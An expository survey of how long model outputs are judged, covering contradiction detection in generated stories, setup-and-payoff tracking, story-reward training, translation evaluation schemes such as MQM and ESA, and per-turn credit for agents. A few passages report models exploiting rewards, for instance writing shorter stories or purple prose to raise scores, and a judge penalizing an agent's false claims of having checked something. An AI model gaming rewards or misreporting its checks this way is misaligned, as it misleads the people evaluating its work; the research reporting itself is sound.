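To judge whether two passages contradict each other, a labeler often needs to see more than those two passages, because many sentences contradict each other in isolation but not in the story. "Ines couldn't swim" and "Ines swam across the harbor" are compatible if she took lessons in chapter 8. The checker in the second row compared every pair of sentences in isolation, and it almost never got the location right. It was a small model, which may explain part of its failure, but a better model would still have no information about the lessons if it were given only the two sentences.

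On the longer stories, no model scored much better at locating errors than it would have by always answering "no error". More reasoning rarely helped. On the short stories, raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high improved its accuracy from 0.55 to 0.63 but lowered its location score from 0.52 to 0.47. On the long stories, the same change lowered its location score from 0.46 to 0.07. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, and its accuracy on short stories rose from 0.66 to 0.73. Ahuja and colleagues observed that reasoning models often stuck with a wrong guess, and that the number of possible contradictions grows at least as fast as the square of the number of sentences.

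The students mostly overlooked details, while the models reported errors that weren't there, for example when a character was bluffing or a fairy tale contained magic.

Two passages can also contradict each other because a third, which would reconcile them, is missing. In one story, a dragon falls asleep for a year, his brothers wake him, and he chases the prince. A model's summary left out the brothers, so the dragon seems to chase the prince while still asleep. The best detector flagged 31% of the original stories in this experiment and at least 45% of each model's summaries. The detector was also a model and was wrong about a quarter of the time on the benchmark, so the difference between these rates is more informative than either rate alone.

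### Counting contradictions in long stories

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models contradict themselves. Its benchmark, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. The paper sorts errors into five categories: timeline and plot, characterization, world-building, factual detail, and narrative style. These are divided into 19 subtypes, such as a character's forgotten ability or a confused point of view. The judge, o4-mini, looks for suspicious passages in each category and compares them in pairs. It labels each contradiction on two spans, quoting both and giving a reason.

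| Writer | Average words | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.305 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 |
| GLM-4.6 | 4,949 | 0.18 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 |
| LongAlign-13B | 1,624 | 0.20 | 3.664 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o made the same number of errors per story, but GPT-4o's stories were about a seventh as long.

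No reader confirmed these counts, and they are probably too low. When the researchers planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories, the automatic checker found only 55% of them. Two professional web novelists did worse, with an F1 score of 0.281 compared with 0.678 for the checker. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that are correct. But the novelists earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days, so their score isn't a good measure of what careful readers can find. The checker also can't distinguish an error from a deliberate surprise. If Ines had lied about not being able to swim, it might count the revelation as a contradiction.

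The amount of text a labeler needs to see depends on the type of error. The two passages in a contradiction about geography were on average 31% of the story's length apart, compared with only 4.7% for confusions of point of view. Someone who labels single chapters would miss most of the geographical contradictions but catch many of the point-of-view confusions.

Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, extended the benchmark to 100,000 words and found that judges stop listing errors long before they have listed them all. A judge that read complete stories reported 3.7 contradictions at 20,000 words and only 9.3 at 100,000. Wan and Chen therefore had the judge read the whole story but report contradictions from only one stretch of it. A contradiction counts if the later of the two conflicting passages falls in roughly the last 10,000 words.

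With this method, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported all 120 contradictions that Wan and Chen planted, including some between statements about 101,000 words apart. An earlier, weaker judge had found 93% in stories of up to 20,000 words but only 53% in those of 50,000 or more. The trouble with length in FlawedFictions therefore probably reflects the limits of the models of that time more than the difficulty of the task. However, the planted statements were conspicuous, and the judge also reported a contradiction of the targeted type in 6 of 24 consistent control pairs.

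### Setups that come to nothing

The key in the coat is a setup without a payoff. *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation* (Yun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides such devices into a *foreshadow*, a *trigger* and a *payoff*. In *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, the foreshadow is that one of Sir Henry's boots disappears from his hotel. The trigger comes when the investigation reveals that there is a hound and that the villain needs something with a scent. The payoff comes when the reader learns that the villain stole the boot to set the hound on Sir Henry. A payoff can be missing, or it can come before its trigger and spoil the suspense.

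A prefix labeler can mark a premature payoff where it happens. A missing payoff becomes a fault only when the novel ends, because until then the author could still supply it. After chapter 19, for example, the key is still an open question. At the end of the novel, the prefix is the whole output. The labeler could then mark the last chapter, as Hard2Verify's annotators do for a missing case in a proof, or go back and mark the key.

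Yun and colleagues collected their examples from human-written summaries of books. GPT-4.1 proposed pairs of sentences, a setup and a payoff. Another model checked that the payoff resolved the setup, and two more models applied four criteria. The setup had to introduce something concrete and unexplained, the payoff had to add new information, and the two had to be some distance apart. The last was that a reader could recognize the setup as deliberate foreshadowing only after seeing the payoff.

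A clue that looks like an ordinary detail until its payoff will still look like one if the payoff never comes. Labelers can therefore notice when a story drops a conspicuous object, such as a key or a boot, but not when the author forgets a subtler clue. Readers may not miss that clue either.

Judges that read a story piece by piece also tend to identify payoffs too soon. When Yun and colleagues revealed the summaries bit by bit, GPT-4.1 mini recognized 58.0% of payoffs at the right point. It made 235 early timing errors and 17 late ones. Their system keeps a list of open setups and checks each one's trigger before allowing a payoff, which raised the share recognized at the right point to 69.8%. In another test, models continued a summary from just before a payoff, and a model judge scored how well the continuation matched the original. GPT-4.1 mini's score rose from 0.569 to 0.911 with the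 system. But the system puts the expected payoff into the prompt, so much of that gain may come from telling the model what to write.

A list of open setups is a small memory that can stand in for the full text. Let $U_k$ be the number of open setups after chapter $k$, with $U_0=0$, and label each chapter $U_{k-1}-U_k$. The labels telescope:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}(U_{k-1}-U_k)=-U_n.$$

The total is the negative of the number of abandoned setups. Chapter 2 gets −1 for introducing the key, and a later chapter that used the key would get +1. The total is correct, but every chapter that plants a clue loses a point for it. A novel without any setups also gets the same total as one that sets up and resolves twenty, because the labels count abandoned setups and don't measure whether a setup was worth including.

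Wan and Chen's writing system keeps such a list, along with notes on characters and past events. When they removed this record, abandoned plot elements rose from 0.53 to 0.84 per 10,000 words, according to their model judge. Even with the record, the system's lists contained about nine open requirements at the end of a 100,000-word novel. Some of these may be deliberate loose ends, or items that the system resolved but didn't cross off.

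### Endings that change what came before

In *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?*, Elkins (2026) asks why models still struggle to write compelling long fiction despite training on so many novels. One reason is the difficulty of what Elkins calls narrative causation. An event in a good story should surprise readers when it happens and seem inevitable when they look back. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth Bennet's discovery that she has misjudged Darcy is a shock, but Austen has already planted clues about Wickham's evasiveness.

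Later events in a story change the value of earlier ones, even though the words on the page stay the same. In a mystery, a casual dinner guest is background until the murder makes the dinner decisive. Elkins compares writing such a story to an optimization problem whose success one can judge fully only when the sequence is complete.

Local labels can still capture this quality. Suppose Ines's brother sank the ferry. In chapter 4 he refuses to board a boat, and in chapter 7 he secretly pays a widow's rent. A prefix labeler, who hasn't read the ending, may well mark both scenes as padding, but full-context labelers can mark them as essential once they have finished the novel. Even the prefix labels could add up to the right total if the last chapter's label included all the credit for what the earlier chapters prepared.

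Surprise is more awkward, because someone who knows the ending can't easily judge how unexpected it was. The evaluator needs two readers for the last chapter, one who has read only up to that point and one who looks back from the end:

| Who sank the ferry | Surprising to the first reader? | Prepared, according to the second? |
|---|---|---|
| The brother | Yes | Yes |
| A man who first appears in the last chapter | Yes | No |
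| The smuggler everyone suspects from chapter 1 | No | Yes |

Requiring both labels picks out the brother. The labels are local in form, but the second reader has to judge how the whole novel leads to its ending, which is most of what judging the whole output would involve. Models have done poorly at that kind of synthesis. Elkins cites NoCha, a benchmark of claims about novels, on which models averaged 59.8% on claims that a single passage could settle and 41.6% on claims that required reasoning across the book. Elkins notes that NoCha doesn't test surprise or inevitability.

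Pacing poses a different problem, because the fault may not belong to any one chapter. Suppose chapters 9, 10 and 11 are all quiet, and cutting any one of them would fix the novel's pace. A full-context labeler could mark one of the three, but the choice would be arbitrary. Marking all three would count one fault three times, and an author who followed the labels and cut them all would remove too much of the story.

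The emotional arc of a story, however, may be easier to recover from local labels than it sounds. Elkins and a colleague score the sentiment of successive segments and smooth the scores into a curve. Each score describes only one segment, but the sequence preserves the arc. An average would lose it, because a novel that moves from grief to joy can have the same mean as one that moves from joy to grief. The curve shows how sentiment rises and falls, but someone still has to decide whether that arc suits the story.

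### Rewarding the stages of a plot

Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026), in *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, trained models on a theory of story structure by the critic Tzvetan Todorov. In this theory a full narrative passes through five stages: an equilibrium, a disruption, the recognition of the disruption, an attempt to repair it, and a new equilibrium. A labeler tags parts of the text with these stages. If $s$ is the number of different stages present, then

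$$\text{narrativity}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if there is no disruption,}\\ \min(s+1,\,5) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A story needs only four stages for full marks, so that it can start in the middle of the action or end on a cliffhanger. Repeating a stage adds nothing, and the other stages count only if there is a disruption, so the score isn't a plain sum.

Liu and colleagues trained three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to rewrite the ending of a five-sentence story after its second sentence was changed. In one example, Kimmy is on a trip to Paris, and the new second sentence says that her plane crashed and killed everyone on board. The model wrote 16 versions for every story, and the reward was a small judge model's score for their narrativity. Another run used a different judge's overall quality score instead. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the models on endings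 written by people.

Gemini 3 Flash then rated the results from 1 to 3 for whether they were logical, causally connected and complete. The table gives the average of each story's lowest rating:

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on human endings | Rewarded for overall quality | Rewarded for narrativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.08 | 2.26 | 2.40 | 2.55 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.94 | 2.32 | 2.02 | 2.52 |
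| Olmo 3 7B | 2.22 | 2.21 | 2.33 | 2.43 |

Human endings scored 2.81. Rewarding the stages worked better than rewarding overall quality, at least with these judges. The two rewards came from different judge models, though, so the comparison is also between those models.

A high narrativity score doesn't guarantee a good story. After fine-tuning on human endings, Llama wrote a story that contradicted itself, in which Kimmy died in the crash and then went sightseeing in Paris. On a sample of 50 prompts, this version scored higher on narrativity than a version trained with narrativity as the reward (4.82 against 4.58), but a reader preferred the rewarded version's stories 72% of the time. This was the only direct test of the trained models with a reader, who was one of the paper's authors and didn't know which model had written which story. The stories were also only five sentences long, which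 leaves little room for pacing or for a clue that matters only much later.

### Scoring chapters against a plan

For a whole book, developers can write the structure into a plan and label each chapter by whether it follows its part of the plan. If the plan puts a brother's refusal in chapter 4 and his confession in chapter 20, a labeler can check both without judging the novel's overall structure. Someone can judge that structure from the plan, which is short enough to read in one sitting.

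The labels then measure how closely the text follows the plan, and models follow it less closely as the book goes on. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) compares every generated chapter with its plan. Chapter 1 scores highest, at 73.1%, and scores drift down in later chapters until much of the planned content no longer appears reliably. A clue missing from chapter 4 might lower that chapter's score by a few points and ruin chapter 20.

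Wan and Chen also trained a small model one chapter at a time. A chapter that misses its target length by more than 20% earns nothing. Otherwise the reward is

$$R=\tfrac12\cdot\frac{C+Q}{2}+\tfrac12\,S,$$

where model judges score the chapter's consistency with earlier ones ($C$), its writing quality ($Q$), and how faithfully the model updated its notes on the story ($S$). The opening chapter has no predecessors, so the consistency judge compares it with its plan instead. No term covers the finished novel. A model that faithfully records the key as unresolved in every chapter can earn full marks for its notes without ever using the key.

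*Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) describes and adapts a reward, proposed by Gurung and Lapata, that draws on real books. A model reads information about the story so far and plans the next chapter. The reward is higher the more the plan helps a second model predict the chapter the human author wrote. This scores a single chapter plan, but the human author probably knew where the book was going, so the reward may carry some knowledge of the ending. It also penalizes a good plan that would lead to a different book.

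### Rewards from a reader of the whole passage

In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) instead reward a continuation according to a single preference between two complete passages. Their reward model generates comments on plot, character and originality before choosing a passage, but only the choice affects the reward. It agreed with professional screenwriters on 68% of pairs. The comparison still does not cover a whole story, because each passage continues an earlier plot and follows an outline for the next segment.

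*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) instead has a judge read the complete story and score two kinds of quality separately. Six positive scores, worth up to 100 points together, cover qualities that have to last through the story, such as narrative arc and pacing, character depth, and voice. Ten penalties, worth up to 151 points together, cover faults that a reader can usually point to, such as clumsy dialogue or inconsistent details. The total is the positive scores minus the penalties, plus small adjustments for anything they don't cover.

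Training models on the sum had side effects. Shorter stories scored too high because they had fewer sentences to penalize, so the researchers scaled the reward by length. Rewarding positive scores also led the models to write purple prose, so the researchers added a penalty for it.

They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on stories of at most 4,000 words. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, its average score rose from 18.5 to 52.1, compared with 68.7 for human stories. On requests for 8,000 to 12,000 words, its score rose from −11.8 to 44.1, although the stories were about 72% of the requested length. Two human annotators also rated outputs for 60 prompts without knowing which model had written them. The trained model won 67.5% of comparisons with its original version, counting ties as half, and was level with a model three times its size.

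The annotators praised its voice and found that its pieces read as finished works rather than loosely related continuations. They also kept noticing contradictory details and confusing transitions. Rajendhran and colleagues penalize incoherence, but a distinctive voice can offset that penalty when the scores are added together.

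## Translation: sentences, documents and marked errors

Machine translation researchers have often had people judge the same texts in parts and as wholes, which is rare for stories or reports. In translating one six-sentence Chinese news article, a professional calls a new app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. A machine translation of the article uses "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different sentences. Someone who rates only one of those sentences may object to "Twitter" but can't know that the name changes.

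### Single sentences and whole articles

In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft made the disputed claim that their system had reached parity with professional translators on Chinese–English news, meaning that ratings of the system's translations and the professionals' didn't differ significantly. The raters were bilingual crowd workers who scored single sentences.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had professional translators judge the same human and machine translations both as isolated sentences and as complete articles of about eight sentences. Each rater saw both versions of a text and picked the better one or declared a tie. Four raters judged adequacy with the Chinese source in front of them, and four others judged fluency from the English alone.

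| Question | Text shown | Chose human | Chose machine | Human share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentence | 86 | 103 | 46% |
| Adequacy | Article | 104 | 74 | 58% |
| Fluency | Sentence | 106 | 66 | 62% |
| Fluency | Article | 99 | 44 | 69% |

When raters judged the adequacy of single sentences, they had no significant preference between the human and machine translations, which agrees with the claim of parity. When they judged whole articles, they preferred the human translation. With ties included in the total, the machine translation won 50% of the adequacy judgments for sentences but 37% for articles, and its share of the fluency judgments fell from 32% to 22%. But raters preferred the human translation for fluency even in isolated sentences, so they could notice some differences without the whole article.

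Läubli and colleagues looked at articles where the sentence judgments were mixed but raters clearly preferred the human translation as a whole. They found that the machine translation had given one app three different names, and that the human translator had linked some sentences with more fitting connectives.

The raters often disagreed with one another. Their agreement was between 0.13 and 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The machine also translated each sentence separately, so it could keep a name consistent only by luck. Newer systems can translate long passages at once. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 translate fiction, and an automatic judge gave it 83.4 out of 100 when it worked segment by segment and 90.0 when it translated about 2,000 words at a time. Errors like the changing app name may therefore be rarer now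 than in 2018.

Raters who judged articles saw more text and answered a question about the whole text, and either difference could explain the experiment's result.

### Seeing the document but scoring its segments

Many evaluators have since adopted only the first change. Their raters see the whole document but score each *segment*, a sentence or a paragraph, and the document gets the mean of those scores. The segment scores are full-context labels, so raters have the information they need to notice that a name changes. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, tested whether that is enough. They took Korean translations of English news, social media posts and literary texts, made by nine systems and a human translator, and presented them in three ways:

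- as isolated segments
- as coherent documents, each from a single translator
- as mixed documents, whose segments came from different translators

Ten professional translators made 18,420 judgments, marking errors in each segment and scoring it from 0 to 100. The average score was 85.56 for isolated segments, 86.11 for coherent documents and 86.93 for mixed ones. The difference between coherent and mixed documents was well within the three points that Kim and colleagues had set as the limit for treating scores as equivalent. The number of marked errors was also equivalent, as were the scores from 14 automatic metrics, including some designed for whole documents.

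Yet people can tell the two kinds of document apart. Kim and colleagues showed three raters pairs of six-segment passages, one coherent and one mixed, and asked which read like the work of a single consistent translator. The raters picked the coherent passage 87.3% of the time.

A rater who scores segments can miss an inconsistency between them. For example, a translator into Korean has to choose how politely to address the reader. If the third segment is formal and the fourth is casual, neither is wrong by itself, as with mixed British and American spelling, so the rater has no obvious place to mark the error. The rater could mark the point where the style switches, but would probably need an instruction to do so.

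Seeing the document affected the scores of individual segments. The scores for isolated segments accounted for 52% of the variation in the scores for mixed documents, but only 20% for coherent ones. Raters apparently used the context when it was coherent, but the average scores were the same.

This makes it more likely that the question, and not just the amount of text, mattered in the 2018 experiment. But it doesn't show how many points the mixed documents should have lost. The raters who recognized the coherent passages were asked about consistency, and some readers may notice a change of style without minding it much.

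### Counting errors in literary translation

The standard way to score a translation by its errors is *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM). A rater highlights each error, assigns it a category such as accuracy, fluency or style, and labels it major or minor. A formula then combines the marks. Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2024), in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, used this one for paragraphs of literature:

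$$\text{MQM}=-\frac{25\,C_{\text{non}}+5\,C_{\text{major}}+C_{\text{minor}}}{\text{number of sentences}}.$$

Here $C_{\text{major}}$ and $C_{\text{minor}}$ are the numbers of major and minor errors, and $C_{\text{non}}$ is the number of passages so bad that they don't count as translation. A paragraph of five sentences with one major and three minor errors scores

$$-\frac{5+3}{5}=-1.6.$$

The rater can only take points away, so the best possible score is 0. If neither has mistakes, a flat translation and a brilliant one both get that score.

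Zhang and colleagues built the LitEval collection from 188 paragraphs of classic and contemporary works, with published human translations and the output of nine systems. The texts were in English, German and Chinese. The team measured how often each way of judging ranked the published translation above those of the best systems, such as GPT-4o and DeepL. They assumed that the published translation should rank higher because professional translators know the whole book and can research its background.

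Students counted errors with MQM, rated each translation's overall quality from 0 to 6, and picked the best and worst translations from a set of four or five. Professional translators rated translations from 0 to 6. GEMBA-MQM, an automatic metric, used GPT-4o mini to list errors in the MQM style.

| Judge | Method | Published translation came out on top |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Error count | 42.7% |
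| Students | Overall rating | 42.5% |
| Students | Choice of best and worst | 81.1% |
| Professionals | Overall rating | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | Error count | 9.6% |

The paper also gives 82.1% for the students' choices, but the discrepancy is too small to matter here.

### Expertise, comparison and ties

Asking the students to rate the whole paragraph was not enough to capture literary quality, since their overall ratings did no better than their error counts. The difference between the students' error counts and the professionals' ratings therefore doesn't by itself show that overall judgments capture literary quality better than error counts do.

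Expertise explains part of the difference, since professionals and students got very different results with the same scale from 0 to 6. The professionals didn't rate the German–Chinese translations, on which the students did especially badly, but the students' ratings still averaged only 48% on the other three language pairs. There were only four professional translators, and they judged samples of the material. They also marked errors freely instead of using MQM, so the study can't show how well error counts by professionals would have done.

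Direct comparison also helped. The same students put the published translation first in 42.5% of cases when they rated translations, and about twice as often when they had to pick the best one. Some of this improvement probably comes from the treatment of ties. Zhang and colleagues count a tie between the published translation and a machine's as a failure of the method, and a student who has to pick the best translation can't leave a tie. Two good translations can easily get the same rating on a seven-value scale, and any two without marked errors both get an MQM score of 0.

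There is still a case against counting errors. The professionals pointed out that literary translators sometimes omit something or slightly change the meaning to make the text work better in the new language. A rater who follows MQM may mark such a choice as an error. Published translations also kept less of the original sentence structure than any of the three strongest machine systems did. 16.6% of GPT-4o's translations had no marked errors but, according to Zhang and colleagues, fell short of the human versions in wording or style.

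Although the students' error counts often failed on single paragraphs, their averages over all paragraphs gave the expected ranking of translators, with the human translations first, 0.4 points ahead of GPT-4o. Combining the error counts with the students' ratings raised the share of paragraphs on which the published translation won by up to 20 percentage points for German–English and by nearly 5 for the other pairs. Some of this gain may come from the second score breaking ties in the first.

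### Marking errors and then scoring the text

*Error Span Annotation* (ESA; Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) combines error marking with an overall score from the same rater. The rater first marks minor and major errors in a segment, without sorting them into categories, then scores the segment from 0 to 100 with the marks still visible. The overall score determines the systems' ranking, and the marking is mainly meant to make the rater look carefully before scoring.

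Kocmi and colleagues could have computed a score from the marks, with 5 points off for a major error and 1 for a minor one. They had several reasons not to:

- **The total depends on length, as with other sums.** Repeating a segment that has two major errors lowers its score from −10 to −20, although the translation is no worse.
- **One mistake can need two marks.** In a German version of "I've entered the burrata dimension", the verb means entering data, and it comes with the wrong auxiliary verb. A rater marked both words.
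- **A text can be weak without containing an error.** The training for raters includes a translation that is correct but doesn't sound natural. Raters learn to mark nothing and give it about 70.

They compared the two scores on English–German translations by 12 systems and a human. Their benchmark was the MQM scores from an earlier, more thorough annotation of the same texts. The table gives Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two scores put the segments in the same order and about 0 if the scores are unrelated.

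| Raters | Overall score | Score computed from their marks |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.227 | 0.170 |
| Second group | 0.250 | 0.236 |

The overall score did better than the raters' own error count in both groups, but only slightly in the second, whose members marked more than twice as many errors per segment. Perhaps a count depends more on thorough marking than an overall score does. The benchmark is also an error count, so the raters' overall scores predicted other people's careful counts better than the raters' own quick counts did. This makes overall scores a good substitute for careful counting, but doesn't show that they capture anything that counting misses.

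A check on the raters' attention supports this explanation. Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words. Raters marked the damage in only 56% of cases but gave the damaged version a lower overall score than the original in 86%, so they sometimes lowered the score for a fault without bothering to mark it.

In other respects the overall scores followed the marks closely. The weights that best predicted the scores treated a major error as 4.8 times as bad as a minor one, almost exactly the ratio in the formula. Dividing the number of errors by the length of the segment would fix the problem with repeated text, but it weakened the correlation between major errors and the overall score from −0.52 to −0.37. Raters seem to have penalized each major error more or less regardless of how much good text surrounded it.

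In ESA, the "overall" score applies to a segment, and Kim and colleagues' raters also used this scheme. Combining error marks with segment scores can therefore still miss an inconsistency that runs through the document.

### Several translations side by side

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) updates the scheme by adding the direct comparison that helped the students. Raters see several translations of the same document side by side, mark errors in each and score every segment from 0 to 100 in steps of five. The instructions describe what the scores mean; for example, 45 to 60 is for a translation that conveys the main ideas but needs substantial revision.

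Zouhar and colleagues tested the method on English–Japanese translations by nine systems and a human, showing raters between one and four translations at a time. Showing three worked best overall. Compared with showing one, it cut the time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and the average gap between two raters' scores for the same translation from 20.0 to 17.0 points. However, when the same rater scored a translation twice, the gap between the two scores was slightly larger with three than with one (10.5 points against 9.7).

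The raters probably agreed better when they saw three translations because seeing alternatives helped them decide how much the errors mattered. They marked fewer errors this way, 1.5 per segment compared with 1.9 when they saw one translation, so finding more errors doesn't explain the better agreement.

The human translation also rose from fifth out of ten when shown alone to third when shown with two or three others. This resembles the LitEval result, but most of these places were only a few points apart. Comparison can introduce its own bias, since a translation scored about half a point lower on average when it appeared with stronger ones. Grouping translations at random keeps this bias from favoring any system.

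The instructions also tell raters to check that technical terms stay consistent across the document, which would cover the app with three names. But raters still score segments, so a rater who notices an inconsistency has to decide which segment should lose points for it.

### One set of marks, two rankings

How often the two kinds of score disagree is a separate question from which is better. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026), 13 professional linguists judged English–Russian translations by seven systems and a human. They gave every error a severity from 1 to 5, and scored each segment from 1 to 100 for accuracy and for fluency.

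The human translation ranked first on the average of accuracy and fluency, with 83.94 against 83.87 for a system called Dubformer. It ranked third, behind Dubformer and Claude 3.5, on an MQM-style count of the errors the same linguists marked. The human translation was the most fluent but only the third most accurate, and the error count depended more on accuracy because the linguists rated errors of meaning as more severe on average than other errors.

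Part of the disagreement comes from the formula rather than the marks. The formula gives 5 points to errors of severity 4 or 5, 1 point to those of severity 2 or 3, and none to the mildest. A translation with three awkward phrases of severity 3 therefore gets 3 points, while one with a single wrong word of severity 5 gets 5.

| Translation | Errors | MQM-style penalty | Sum of severities |
|---|---|---|---|
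| Awkward | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Inaccurate | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The awkward translation scores better than the other under the first rule but worse under the second. When Popov and colleagues added up the severities, the human translation moved from third place to second, and the top three no longer differed significantly. The local labels had recorded the awkwardness of the machine translations, but the MQM formula gave it little weight.

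The linguists took a median of 6.3 minutes per segment and found 4.66 errors on average, while the raters in the original translation contest took about 34 seconds and found 0.65. In the contest's data for the same texts, error counts and overall scores disagreed in the opposite direction, and the human translation ranked first by error count and third by overall score. So overall scores don't reliably favor human translators over machines, and the care that raters take can matter as much as the kind of score.

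### When error counts are enough

The best evidence that error counts can substitute for an overall judgment comes from Tan and colleagues, who tested whether models improve literary translations by revising them. Professional translation companies assessed more than a million translated words in seven language directions. For each passage, raters marked MQM-style errors and then gave an overall score from 0 to 100.

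Four models each produced an initial translation and three revised versions. For one version, the model simply tried to improve the text; for another, it listed the errors first; and for the third, it followed a longer procedure with separate steps for research, drafting, revision and proofreading. The table shows how much each revised version's scores differed from those of the initial translation, first for the score computed from the marked errors and then for the overall score. Higher is better for both.

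| Model | Simple revision | List errors, then revise | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +12.2 / +3.7 | +8.4 / +2.4 | −3.3 / −5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | +4.4 / +1.3 | +3.3 / +0.4 | −1.5 / −0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +7.8 / +3.1 | +1.7 / +0.7 | −4.2 / −1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | +5.6 / +2.0 | +5.5 / +1.5 | −7.2 / −1.7 |

For all four models, simple revision ranked first on both scores, followed by revision after listing errors, the initial translation, and finally the multi-step procedure. A developer would have chosen the same strategy using either score.

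The error and overall scores agree less completely across models. For example, Qwen3's simple revision had a slightly better error score than DeepSeek-V3's initial translation (46.2 against 45.6) but a worse overall score (76.8 against 78.4). Still, their rank correlation across all 16 combinations of model and strategy is about 0.95.

The study's design made the two scores likely to agree. The same people gave both, and they gave the overall score just after marking the errors, which probably influenced it. They also judged the documents in chunks, so an inconsistency between distant chunks could have affected neither score. The revisions mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, and raters can mark problems of those kinds in a span. Translation strategies that differ in how well they preserve a narrator's voice over a whole book might be harder to rank by counting errors.

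### Marks for good wording

Raters can also mark what a translator did well. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine', but readers still prefer human*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) had 15 keen readers compare published English translations of 15 recent novels with AI translations, using openings of about 8,000 words. Two readers read both versions of each opening in full, without knowing which was which, and said which they would rather continue. After a break of at least a day, they compared the versions in chunks of about 300 words. For each pair of chunks, they highlighted especially good and poor wording and chose the one they preferred.

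The readers chose the human translation in 19 of 30 judgments of whole openings (63%) and 522 of 772 judgments of chunks (68%). The shares are similar, but only the result for chunks is statistically significant. The main advantage of using chunks here was the much larger number of judgments.

The highlights closely matched the readers' choices. Ferstler and colleagues subtracted the words marked as poor from those marked as good. Leaving out ties, readers preferred the version with the higher result in 691 of 755 cases (91.5%). Counting highlighted spans instead of words raised the match to 95.8%. So a simple sum of local labels almost reproduced the judgment of the chunk, even for literary style, which error counts are supposed to miss. Readers highlighted 107.8 good words per 1,000 in the human translations and 68.5 in the AI ones, a difference MQM would not have measured.

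Some readers may have chosen the chunk they liked first and then looked for wording to justify the choice, which would make the match less impressive. The result also applies to chunks, not whole openings. Two readers of the same book preferred the same version of a chunk 63.7% of the time, but they agreed on the whole opening for only 6 of the 15 books. Readers' beliefs about who translated each version may have influenced their verdicts on whole openings. Readers preferred the version they thought was human in 28 of 30 cases, although they correctly identified the AI version in only 17.

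Readers may also combine the same strengths and weaknesses differently. The AI translations were more uneven. Readers marked at least 100 words per 1,000 as poor in 41.7% of the AI chunks, compared with 11.9% of the human ones. One reader may forgive a few clumsy pages in an otherwise vivid opening, judging it by something like the mean of its chunks. Another may lose interest at the first clumsy page, which is closer to judging the opening by its worst chunk, so no single aggregation rule could match both readers.

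## Agents: scores for actions and the quality of a plan

Suppose an agent has 12 actions in which to find and book a room for a workshop. Booking takes three actions, which are to hold the room, pay and confirm. Each search finds a slightly better room than the last. A judge who asks whether each action produced something new and useful scores each search 1 and each routine booking action 0.

| Searches before booking | Sum of labels | Value of the result |
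|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 |

After a tenth search the agent can no longer complete a booking, but the sum of the labels keeps rising.

A good strategy is more than a list of good actions. The agent has to budget its time, because a search uses a larger share of the remaining actions when few are left. It has to commit to one room, since alternating between two half-finished bookings may leave it with neither. Order matters too. If the workshop already has a room, the agent should confirm the new one before canceling the old one. Some actions are useful only if a later one follows, such as holding a room, which achieves nothing unless the agent then confirms it.

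These are all interactions between actions, so labeling each action in isolation misses them. A prefix labeler who tracks the remaining actions could mark the tenth search as the mistake, but only by judging whether the search made a good booking more likely rather than whether it found something.

### An editing agent that kept looking

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained an agent that also had to choose between looking and finishing. They built 797 movie-trailer editing tasks from 49 films and their released trailers. The tasks are of four types:

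- **Content Selection:** pick the shots that belong in a stretch of the trailer.
- **Narrative Sequencing:** put the shots in order.
- **Rough Cut:** choose where each shot starts and ends.
- **Fine Cut:** add the sound and transitions, and render the video.

The agent is based on Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, and has at most 100 turns per task, in which it can inspect footage, run commands and write files. When it stops, its result gets an outcome score from 0 to 1. For the first two types of task, a program compares the result with the real trailer. For Fine Cut, the model Gemini 3.1 Pro judges the finished video. Rough Cut combines both methods.

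In the simplest version of the training, the agent attempts each task eight times. Every turn of an attempt gets the same credit, which depends on how the attempt's outcome score compares with the average of the eight. A second version adds a score for each turn:

$$\text{credit}=\text{outcome credit}+\lambda\times\text{turn credit},\qquad \lambda=0.5.$$

The turn credit compares a turn's score with the scores of the same-numbered turns in the other attempts. A different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scores each turn three times, and the turn's score is the average of the valid results. A turn gets +1 if it yields new relevant information, makes a verified correction or clearly advances the edit, 0 if it is a routine file operation, and −1 if it contains an error or a false claim of having checked something. The judge reads ten turns at a time, along with earlier history, but may cite only evidence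 available by the turn it is scoring, so the scores are close to prefix labels.

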